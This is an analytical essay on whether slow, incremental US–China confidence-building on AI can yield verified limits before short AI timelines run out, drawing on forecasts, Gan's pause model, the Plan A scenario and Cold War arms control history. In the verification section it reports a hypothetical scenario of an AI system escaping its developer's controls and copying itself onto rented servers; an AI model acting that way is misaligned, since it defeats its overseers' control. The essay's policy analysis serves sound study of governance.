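# Whether incremental confidence-building is too slow for short AI timelines

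## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments that worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence usually begin with small steps, such as opening a hotline, exchanging notices or sending experts to talk. They hope the resulting trust will later support binding limits. The method comes from the Cold War, when it took a long time. At a 1975 conference in Helsinki, thirty-five states agreed to notify one another, voluntarily, of major military activities. Verifiable measures followed in 1986, and the 1990 Vienna Document provided for on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. These dates come from Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

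Suppose that getting from first talks to verified limits on AI also takes fifteen years, and that AI able to transform the economy or the balance of power arrives in five. The limits would then come ten years late, even if every step succeeded and nobody cheated or walked out.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely, and if the date is distant enough, the slow pace of confidence-building is not a problem. For anyone who takes the earlier dates seriously, the question is whether incremental confidence-building is still worth the effort and, if so, what purpose it serves.

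### Terms

A *confidence-building measure* is a small, usually voluntary step between states that reduces mistrust without limiting what either side can build. For example, China and the United States agreed in September 2026, after a summit in Washington, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press).

Definitions of confidence-building vary. Puscas includes "constraint" measures, such as a cap on how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops a state may hold in three years. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, also counts arms control as one kind of confidence-building. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates the two. In its account, states forgo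 certain weapons or uses of them under arms control, while confidence-building works mainly through transparency, notification and monitoring. This narrower usage suits the dispute better because the dispute is partly about whether confidence-building leads to arms control.

A *binding agreement* is a commitment that states accept as legally obligatory. The best-known US–Chinese understanding on AI does not meet this definition. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but not the policy itself.

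Legal force has limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would keep an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, since few material penalties could be imposed on them. A binding treaty can also require very little. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the pandemic treaty, which governments proposed in 2021 without agreeing on what it should achieve. It ended up with almost no firm commitments.

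*Verification* means checking, through inspection, monitoring or intelligence, that parties are keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's controls and copies itself onto rented servers. Governments manage to delete it, but the incident frightens them into restricting the size of new training runs, the large computations that produce AI models. Each government then needs a way to verify that the others are complying.

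*Entry into force* is the date when a signed treaty begins to bind its parties. This usually follows ratification, the formal approval each state gives at home.

*Transformative AI* means AI able to change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most office and laboratory work would qualify. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as "AI will be able to do most office work by 2031".

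### Three positions

People who favour small steps tend to claim both that modest measures are worth having in themselves and that they can lead to something larger. CNAS holds that measures to start a dialogue can sometimes be "an end in themselves". Puscas quotes the UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda, which presents voluntary measures as a possible "baseline for the pursuit of legally binding measures". Romansky thinks such measures remain useful both alone and alongside a treaty.

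Recent proposals for the United States and China follow similar reasoning. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, wants the two countries to lay a foundation that everyone else can build on. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a proposal to gradually extend the bilateral 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. MacCarthy and Schonander, the most cautious of the group, want government experts to compare methods of testing AI models and reducing their risks, without any bargaining. Discussion of red lines might eventually follow, once gradual confidence-building has restored some trust, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

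Governments disagree about where such steps should lead. Puscas found that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insisted that confidence-building must not replace a treaty, while others treated it as a goal in its own right. Türkiye asked for a step-by-step approach that prioritized these measures. Britain argued that even a treaty would need such measures to work in practice.

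People claim that small steps lead to large ones with more confidence than the evidence supports. Romansky writes that Cold War measures laid the foundations for treaties between the nuclear powers, citing the CNAS report. But the history in that report is mixed. The hotline between Washington and Moscow did come first, in 1963. The other main example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement on dangerous naval manoeuvres, is weak evidence that such measures prepare the way for treaties, because it was signed in 1972 as part of the first strategic arms limitation accord.

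A second camp thinks that diplomacy is too slow to get ahead of AI. In the March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argued that preventive agreements are nearly impossible. Part of the argument is that the United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and needs little from others, and that both great powers would have to expose closely guarded models to outside inspection.

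The more original part of Leicht's argument is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is while their negotiators talk. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject. As AI became a matter of economic policy and, to some extent, of security, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. They had little reason to trust compromises made by people with other priorities, and the law almost failed. On this account, a slow negotiation not only finishes late but also leaves time for surprises in the technology to undo what the negotiators have already settled.

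That is a serious objection to long bargaining over limits. It has less force against a hotline, because setting one up doesn't require governments to agree on what AI is worth, so a newly alarmed minister would have little to renegotiate. Events since the essay appeared fit this reading. The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which restricts what anyone may develop.

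*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* accepts that diplomacy is slow but treats this as a reason to start now, even for readers who expect fully general AI to be a decade away. The essay also concedes that the world was lucky with nuclear weapons, because states built them slowly for two decades and a norm against using them had time to form. People who expect short timelines doubt that AI will leave such an interval.

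The third position is that a crisis could make binding coordination possible. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) agree with Leicht that current interests make such coordination close to impossible. They expect a severe shock to change that until attention moves on, since an emergency speeds up decisions and weakens the actors who would normally block them. In their reading, past crises have not reliably produced good rules by themselves, and they expect the result to depend largely on what governments have prepared. The preparations they list include draft treaty frameworks, safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies, procedures for shutting down a model, and diplomatic back-channels.

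Leicht also belongs partly in this camp, having urged policy researchers to keep workable proposals "in the drawer" for a crisis meeting at two in the morning. But Leicht expects many small deals on narrow problems, while Wilkinson and colleagues think a well-prepared response could bring rapid and binding change.

The camps' recommendations overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Chatham House lists back-channels and expert networks for use in an emergency, and CNAS recommends much the same contacts for building trust in calm periods. Some proposals combine these approaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, contains the full text of a sample treaty and a plan for putting it into effect in stages. The camps disagree mainly about what small steps can be expected to lead to, and about how much work should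 go into drafts and institutions that nobody can use yet.

### Waiting, negotiating and implementing

"Fifteen years" can describe three different delays. States may wait years before they talk seriously. The talks themselves take time. After signature, a treaty still needs ratification, and it needs inspectors, instruments and procedures before anyone can check compliance. An agreement arrives in time only if

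waiting time + negotiating time + implementing time < time until transformative AI.

Writers on both sides often quote a single total, or treat one of the three as the whole. This can be misleading, as the hotline shows. According to CNAS, the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the two governments to look for better ways to communicate, and they signed the hotline memorandum less than a year later. The diplomacy looks fast if you count from the crisis, but slow if you count from when both sides first had nuclear weapons.

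The waiting period can include time spent in talks. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and Romansky records eleven guiding principles from that forum in 2019, none of them legally binding. Delegates who meet every year without a mandate to draft binding rules are still in the waiting period for this calculation. Waiting can also resume after talks have begun. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze after that meeting, which the two countries' leaders promised to end in their agreement of May 2026.

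Different kinds of delay have different remedies. A crisis or a change of leadership can end the waiting, and a ready draft or fewer parties may speed up the negotiating, but inspectors would still need to be trained. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), Asia Society's analysis of the planned US–Chinese talks, attributes much of the difficulty to practical problems like this one. In both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the authority to act on the results, and the officials with authority lack the expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates leading models under voluntary arrangements and has no authority over their release. Until that changes, Asia Society expects an endorsement by the two presidents to yield "a channel rather than a process". It foresees at least one to two years of work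 towards a layered set of technical exchanges and narrow measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fifteen years consist of nine spent waiting, two negotiating and four implementing, and that transformative AI is five years away. A crisis tomorrow would remove the nine years of waiting, but the remaining six would still be too many. If engineers and officials had already built most of the inspection system, so that implementing took one year, the total would fall to three, and the crisis could come as late as two years from now and still leave just enough time. Meeting the deadline in this example therefore requires both preparation and a crisis or some other event that gets governments to negotiate.

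### Measures that work without a treaty

This arithmetic depends on the assumption that a confidence-building measure counts only if a treaty follows. The original purpose of these measures was more modest: CNAS writes that after the Cuban Missile Crisis, both superpowers accepted that war might come, and wanted to be sure that any war would be deliberate. A hotline serves that purpose as soon as it is working. Puscas notes that the two governments used theirs on several occasions, including during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

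A confidence-building measure can limit the damage from a conflict even if it fails to prevent one. The rules India and China had agreed on for their disputed Himalayan border did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But CNAS judges that the rules probably reduced the death toll, because soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005.

AI creates similar risks of accidents. If a military drone running on its own software crosses a border or fires on a ship, the other side cannot easily tell whether it was following an order or malfunctioning. A direct line between the two militaries lets one ask and the other explain before anyone retaliates. Romansky adds that exchanging information can be useful even where verification is impossible, which matters for AI because satellites cannot photograph software. By this standard, the incident channel of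 September 2026 could prove worthwhile in a single crisis, even with no treaty in prospect.

Unofficial contacts can also outlast official ones. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has run for twelve rounds since October 2019, through a pandemic and a trade war. CNAS acknowledges that such meetings carry little risk because they commit governments to nothing, and that their benefits are limited for the same reason.

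Voluntary measures can also decay. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but Puscas describes the filings as scant and inconsistent, and attributes this more to unwillingness than to lack of staff. CNAS found that in cyberspace, the major powers had no clearly shared interest on which to build such measures.

The larger limitation of CNAS's case for small steps is its scope. CNAS was writing in 2021 about armed forces that were adopting AI slowly and about wars that nobody intended, and its case is strong for those situations. Much of the present alarm is about companies and governments deliberately building ever more capable systems, whose risks do not depend on a misunderstanding between states. An incident channel may help contain the consequences when such a system goes wrong, but it does not stop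 either side from building the next one.

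## How much time AI forecasts leave for an agreement

Whether diplomacy is too slow depends on the deadline, and forecasters do not all predict the timing of the same event. Some estimate when AI will take over programming at AI companies. Others estimate when it will match the best human experts at nearly everything, which could come a year or more than a decade later.

### Milestones and dates

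The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that updated its estimates in August 2026. Its forecasters define an *Automated Coder* as an AI so useful for software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using it. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which is closer to transformative AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder milestone matters to negotiators because an AI that writes the code for AI research may lead to top-expert-dominating AI soon afterwards.

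Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gave median dates for the Automated Coder in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A third, Brendan Halstead, gave odds in August. Kokotajlo also gave a date for the full automation of AI research in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a simpler model to forecast almost the same event in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

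| Milestone | Forecaster | Estimate | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 (median) | about 1.5 years |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | mid-2030 (median) | about 3.5 years |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | about 3 and 8 years |
| Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 (median) | about 2 years |
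| 99% automation of AI research | METR | about 2032 | 5 years or slightly more |

The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In all its forecasts, the group now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasts therefore show the deadline diplomats face if nobody intervenes.

These dates depend heavily on a few guesses. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the gain doubles every ten months instead, the date moves to early 2030. If it doubles every five months but programmers are now only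 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to spring 2030. Part of the evidence for the speed-up comes from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own, and the forecasters suspect those employees of exaggerating.

Older versions of the model were even more fragile. METR pointed out in February that changing one parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggested using measures such as programmers' speed-up instead. The AI Futures Project has since given that measure the most weight. Two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on the length of tasks AI can complete, produce similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent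 forecasts would be. They also note that many other researchers expect later dates, while some researchers at AI companies expect earlier ones.

The time from Automated Coder to top-expert AI is even harder to forecast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this step range from 9 to 18 months. Its forecasters also give a one-in-ten chance that the step will take much longer, from over 3.6 years by one forecaster's estimate to over 15.5 years by another's.

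A process that took fifteen years from now would end in late 2041, later than every central estimate in the table. A six-year process would also end after all of them, except possibly METR's. A three-year process would end at the end of 2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder but before Lifland's. It might also end just before top-expert AI arrives on Kokotajlo's dates, if that second step took the full 18 months.

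Confidence-building has more time at the slower end of the distribution. Halstead's figures leave a one-in-five chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035. In that case, a six-year process would finish at least two years early. A fifteen-year process would need a late Automated Coder and probably a slow step from there to top-expert AI as well. Someone who accepts these forecasts can reasonably support patient diplomacy as preparation for the slower cases, but should not expect it to produce limits in the typical case.

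### Plan A

In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and two colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of an agreement they call Plan A. They recommend the agreement but do not predict that it will happen. In their scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan works by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

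In the schedule Hamamoto (2026) sets out in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States proposes cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power, and most other countries have joined. The members agree on principles for restarting research in 2030. Development then continues under inspection until 2035, when the members pause it with AI at the level of top human experts, and restarts in 2040.

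This allows about a year for an offer, an acceptance, mutual inspections and near-universal membership. The path from Helsinki to the Vienna Document took fifteen years. Larsen and colleagues save time partly by reversing the usual order. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a pause followed by a long period of negotiation. Governments start with a crude ban that inspectors can check fairly easily, and work out the detailed rules while nobody is training new models.

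The schedule also depends on both governments wanting a deal at the same time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why they would in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, alarming advances have convinced Washington by the late 2020s that it is losing control. Beijing has similar fears, and an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. Alexander acknowledges that the writers chose to make the American government wise. He also estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years from ready, so engineers would have to start well before the offer.

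In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes Plan A as continuing coordination rather than a single treaty signing. He compares it to how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the war, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Governments could hardly set that up in a few weeks if their officials had never met, so even people who expect short timelines have a reason to support expert dialogues.

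The scenario is least convincing about the bargaining. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries facing a shared danger must still agree on who keeps the technological lead, who may inspect sites linked to the military and how to divide the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States would find hardest to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Larsen and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty. In one of their alternative scenarios, which Hamamoto summarises, an American president spends a year talking to China, other governments and company heads, but the deal collapses because the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres.

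The authors themselves give low odds to Plan A or something like it. Rodriguez and Cox give their range as 5–20%, and Hamamoto reports 3–15% from a supplement to the scenario. The same supplement puts the chance of a near-full-speed race at 25–50%. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the whole AI research process had about a 50% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. If that happens, even the one-year diplomacy of 2029 would start too late to prevent it.

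### Restraint by one country

An agreement reached in time must also last. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how long two rivals could sustain a pause. The model covers the period from when the leading country has an Automated Coder to the arrival of top-expert AI, which takes 18 months at full speed.

The other country, the follower, starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed by the leader. In each month,

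follower's progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap.

Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

If the leader stops, the follower closes in quickly at first, because it still has a lot to copy. Diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the starting gap is *G* and diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap each month,

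catch-up time = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*.

The ratio *dG*/*a* compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops. When it is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a six-month lead gives the leader twelve months. Gan took both the six-month and twelve-month figures from the AI Futures Project and chose the rates of diffusion and own research to fit them, so the twelve months is not an independent result.

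A country that pauses alone therefore has a year before its rival overtakes it. Slowing down instead of stopping is safer, but a leader that advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research will eventually lose its lead unless it reaches the finish first. Kokotajlo draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism. He argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

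In Gan's model, rules that make one country safer can make the world more dangerous. If one ignores the rival, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the rival is racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and this lets the rival's unrestrained programme catch up. The 75% starting figure is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project example, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

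If both countries stop, neither loses ground and both can continue safety research. Each would still gain by secretly carrying on.

### The response window

The *response window* is the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement. If the follower breaks it, Gan calculates the window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The baseline case sets this restart time to zero.

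The window for detecting a breach shrinks even if both countries comply, because their AI stays frozen while they keep installing chips. A secret programme that begins later has more computing power, so it closes the same gap faster. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day would need only 8.61 if it waited a year, and 5.74 if it waited two. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

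Better monitoring can make up for the lost time, but governments have to be willing to pay for it. To find out how much they would pay, Gan assigns each government a value for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer
- 0.6 for staying paused while the rival advances

A government that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, because doing so gives it 1.0 instead of 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it would get if it were not caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, where its average payoff falls to 2.5, the same as for complying.

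As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%. If monitoring would produce *m* findings a month against a cheater, *m* must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months to deter cheating. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so a government would do better to race if monitoring lowered its payoff by more than 1.5. The highest monitoring rate it will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

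| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, both governments could rationally join the agreement and keep to it. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would accept the burden of making that possible.

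The 32% threshold is a low standard of deterrence, because a government that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. Governments that feared for their survival would probably want better odds, but on Gan's figures even a 50% chance of timely detection would cost slightly more than 1.5 on the first day of the pause.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
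|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | never |

Matched safety research makes the pause less risky, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months in that case comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After 31.8 months, the scheduled restart would arrive before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to 13.79 months, more than the 12 available at the start.

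Gan acknowledges that these results depend heavily on chosen numbers. No evidence guides the values that governments place on survival or strategic control, the cost of monitoring is illustrative, and the calibration describes a scenario. When Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those of the simulated scenario, where an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even after a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. With a much lower assumed risk, the agreement fails almost at once.

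The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the baseline calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after its scheduled restart. The result matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it before the other caught up.

Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass, and a five-year pause from 2035 is far longer than any of the periods above. By 2035 many companies and countries would have caught up with the frontier, and Gan finds that near-equals have less time to respond. But a cheater in Gan's model runs its full normal programme on a growing stock of chips, while Plan A's inspectors would leave a cheater with very little hardware. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5% of existing chips and reports an estimate that a secret project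 would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. If inspections worked that well, the response window would be much longer than Gan's.

Gan's model measures time from when a pause takes effect, so it doesn't cover how long governments take to agree on one. It fits the first pause in Plan A, in 2029, better than the second, because the first begins when AI is near the Automated Coder level, where Gan's model also begins. The 2029 pause has to hold only while governments negotiate the rules for restarting, which takes about a year in the scenario. If those talks lasted more than nineteen months, the pause could fail before the rules were ready, based on Gan's baseline figures.

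## Where the years went in Cold War arms control

Most of the evidence on how long governments take to agree on limits comes from the Cold War. The usual figure of fifteen years is the time between the Helsinki agreement of August 1975 and November 1990, when NATO and Warsaw Pact governments signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The treaty capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft each alliance could keep in Europe.

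That interval covers several negotiations and the gaps between them. The first table gives the main dates for six Cold War negotiations, and the second converts them into durations. "First proposal" means the date when one side officially proposed the talks, and choosing that date is partly a matter of judgement.

| Negotiation | First proposal | Formal talks open | Signature | Entry into force | Cuts complete |
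|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | none required |
| SALT I (long-range missiles) | Dec 1966 | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | none required |
| INF (medium-range missiles) | late 1979 | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | May 1991 |
| START (long-range weapons) | May 1982 | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Dec 2001 |
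| Vienna force talks | June 1968 | 30 Oct 1973 | none; ended 2 Feb 1989 | – | – |
| CFE | April 1986 | 9 March 1989 | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | Nov 1995 |

| Negotiation | Waiting | Negotiating | Ratifying | Implementing | What used most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 3 y 6 m | 4 y 9 m | 2 m | none | on-site inspection |
| SALT I | 2 y 11 m | 2 y 6 m | 4 m | none | other quarrels, change of president, definitions |
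| INF | 2 y | 6 y | 6 m | 3 y | walkout, linkage, inspection |
| START | under 2 m | 9 y 1 m | 3 y 4 m | 7 y | linkage, definitions, Soviet collapse |
| Vienna force talks | 5 y 4 m | 15 y 3 m | – | – | troop counts, inspection |
| CFE | 2 y 11 m | 1 y 8 m | 2 y | 3 y | agreeing what to negotiate, ratification |

By this count, the five successful negotiations involved about twice as much time in talks as waiting for talks to begin. But some of the time in talks was also spent waiting, so judging whether bargaining is slow requires separating the waiting from the bargaining within the talks.

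### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the most persistent obstacle over the next eight years was how to detect secret tests, especially underground ones.

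In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that other countries' instruments would record any nuclear explosion, so a simple promise not to test would be enough. President Eisenhower replied that instruments were sure to detect only the largest tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a control system with 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

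The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks that October. New data from American underground tests then showed that the experts' methods worked less well than they had believed, which strengthened the case for inspections just as Moscow was trying to limit them. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. The two countries also disagreed about who would inspect, how large an area inspectors could search and whether Moscow could veto a visit.

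Other disputes added to the delay. Until January 1959, the United States and Britain would stop testing only if other disarmament measures went ahead, and Khrushchev imposed a similar condition in June 1961. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, the talks were dead from then until the Kennedy administration reopened them the following spring.

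A quicker treaty was available for nearly two years before anyone signed it. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Moscow had just resumed testing and refused. It rejected another limited ban in 1962. The Cuban Missile Crisis that October led to the hotline of 1963 and made both governments want to ease tensions, but they kept arguing about the number of inspections into the spring. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later.

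The test ban talks were quick because the negotiators had dropped the hardest problem, underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that excluding these tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Excluding them also removed the need for an implementing period, since both sides already had the instruments to check compliance.

The treaty was much weaker as a result. Kennedy won the support of the US military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and underground testing continued for three more decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Kimball and Boese think this also weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests, the original aim of the 1958 talks, until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

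### SALT I

SALT I was the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union took longer to start the talks than to complete them. The United States proposed them in December 1966, and according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the Soviet Union gave no clear answer until May 1968. The two governments were about to announce a date that August when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the United States postponed the talks.

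Moscow declared itself ready for talks again on 20 January 1969, the day President Nixon took office. Nixon supported talks but first ordered a long review of the issues, according to Russian Life (2007). The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII, SALT I, 1969–1972* documents the American preparations from late January to mid-November. Nixon also hoped to use the talks as leverage in other disputes, and he held that hope until the spring of 1970, according to Tal's *SALT Begins*.

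While the governments waited, engineers kept developing missiles that carried several warheads each. SALT I froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, so both sides could keep adding warheads. A delay that lets the technology advance beyond what an agreement limits is worse than one that only makes the agreement late, and it should most worry anyone negotiating over AI.

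Once the talks began, the main dispute was about definitions. The Soviet Union insisted on including American "forward-based" weapons, such as aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and this caused an impasse (NTI, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*). In May 1971 the two governments agreed to focus on missile defences and a provisional freeze on some offensive weapons, leaving the rest for later. They signed a year later. The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) shows that Congress approved it four months after the signing and that it took effect within days.

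SALT I needed no inspectors. It limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could count them reliably, unlike the missiles themselves. The United States had proposed a similar freeze in 1964 that required inspections on the ground, and the proposal failed.

### Why inspection caused deadlock

Satellites and seismographs let a government check on its rival from outside. Agreements that need access to the rival's territory are much harder to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspector who can check whether a base holds banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

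In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides compared with an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for complying. The cheater loses the reward if its secret programme succeeds and so becomes obvious, which has probability *λ* in each period. It also loses the reward if the watching state detects the programme before it succeeds, which has probability *τ*. On the right, *G* is what the cheater would gain from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them.

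If spies and satellites make *τ* high enough, nobody needs inspectors. If they do not, inspectors can raise it. But whatever else the inspectors learn improves the watching state's prospects in a war, which makes the inspected state less secure. An agreement is then possible only if

least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring the inspected state can safely allow.

When this condition fails, haggling over the number of visits is useless, because every number is too low for one side or too high for the other.

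Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want other countries to see how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq after 1991, the office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents.

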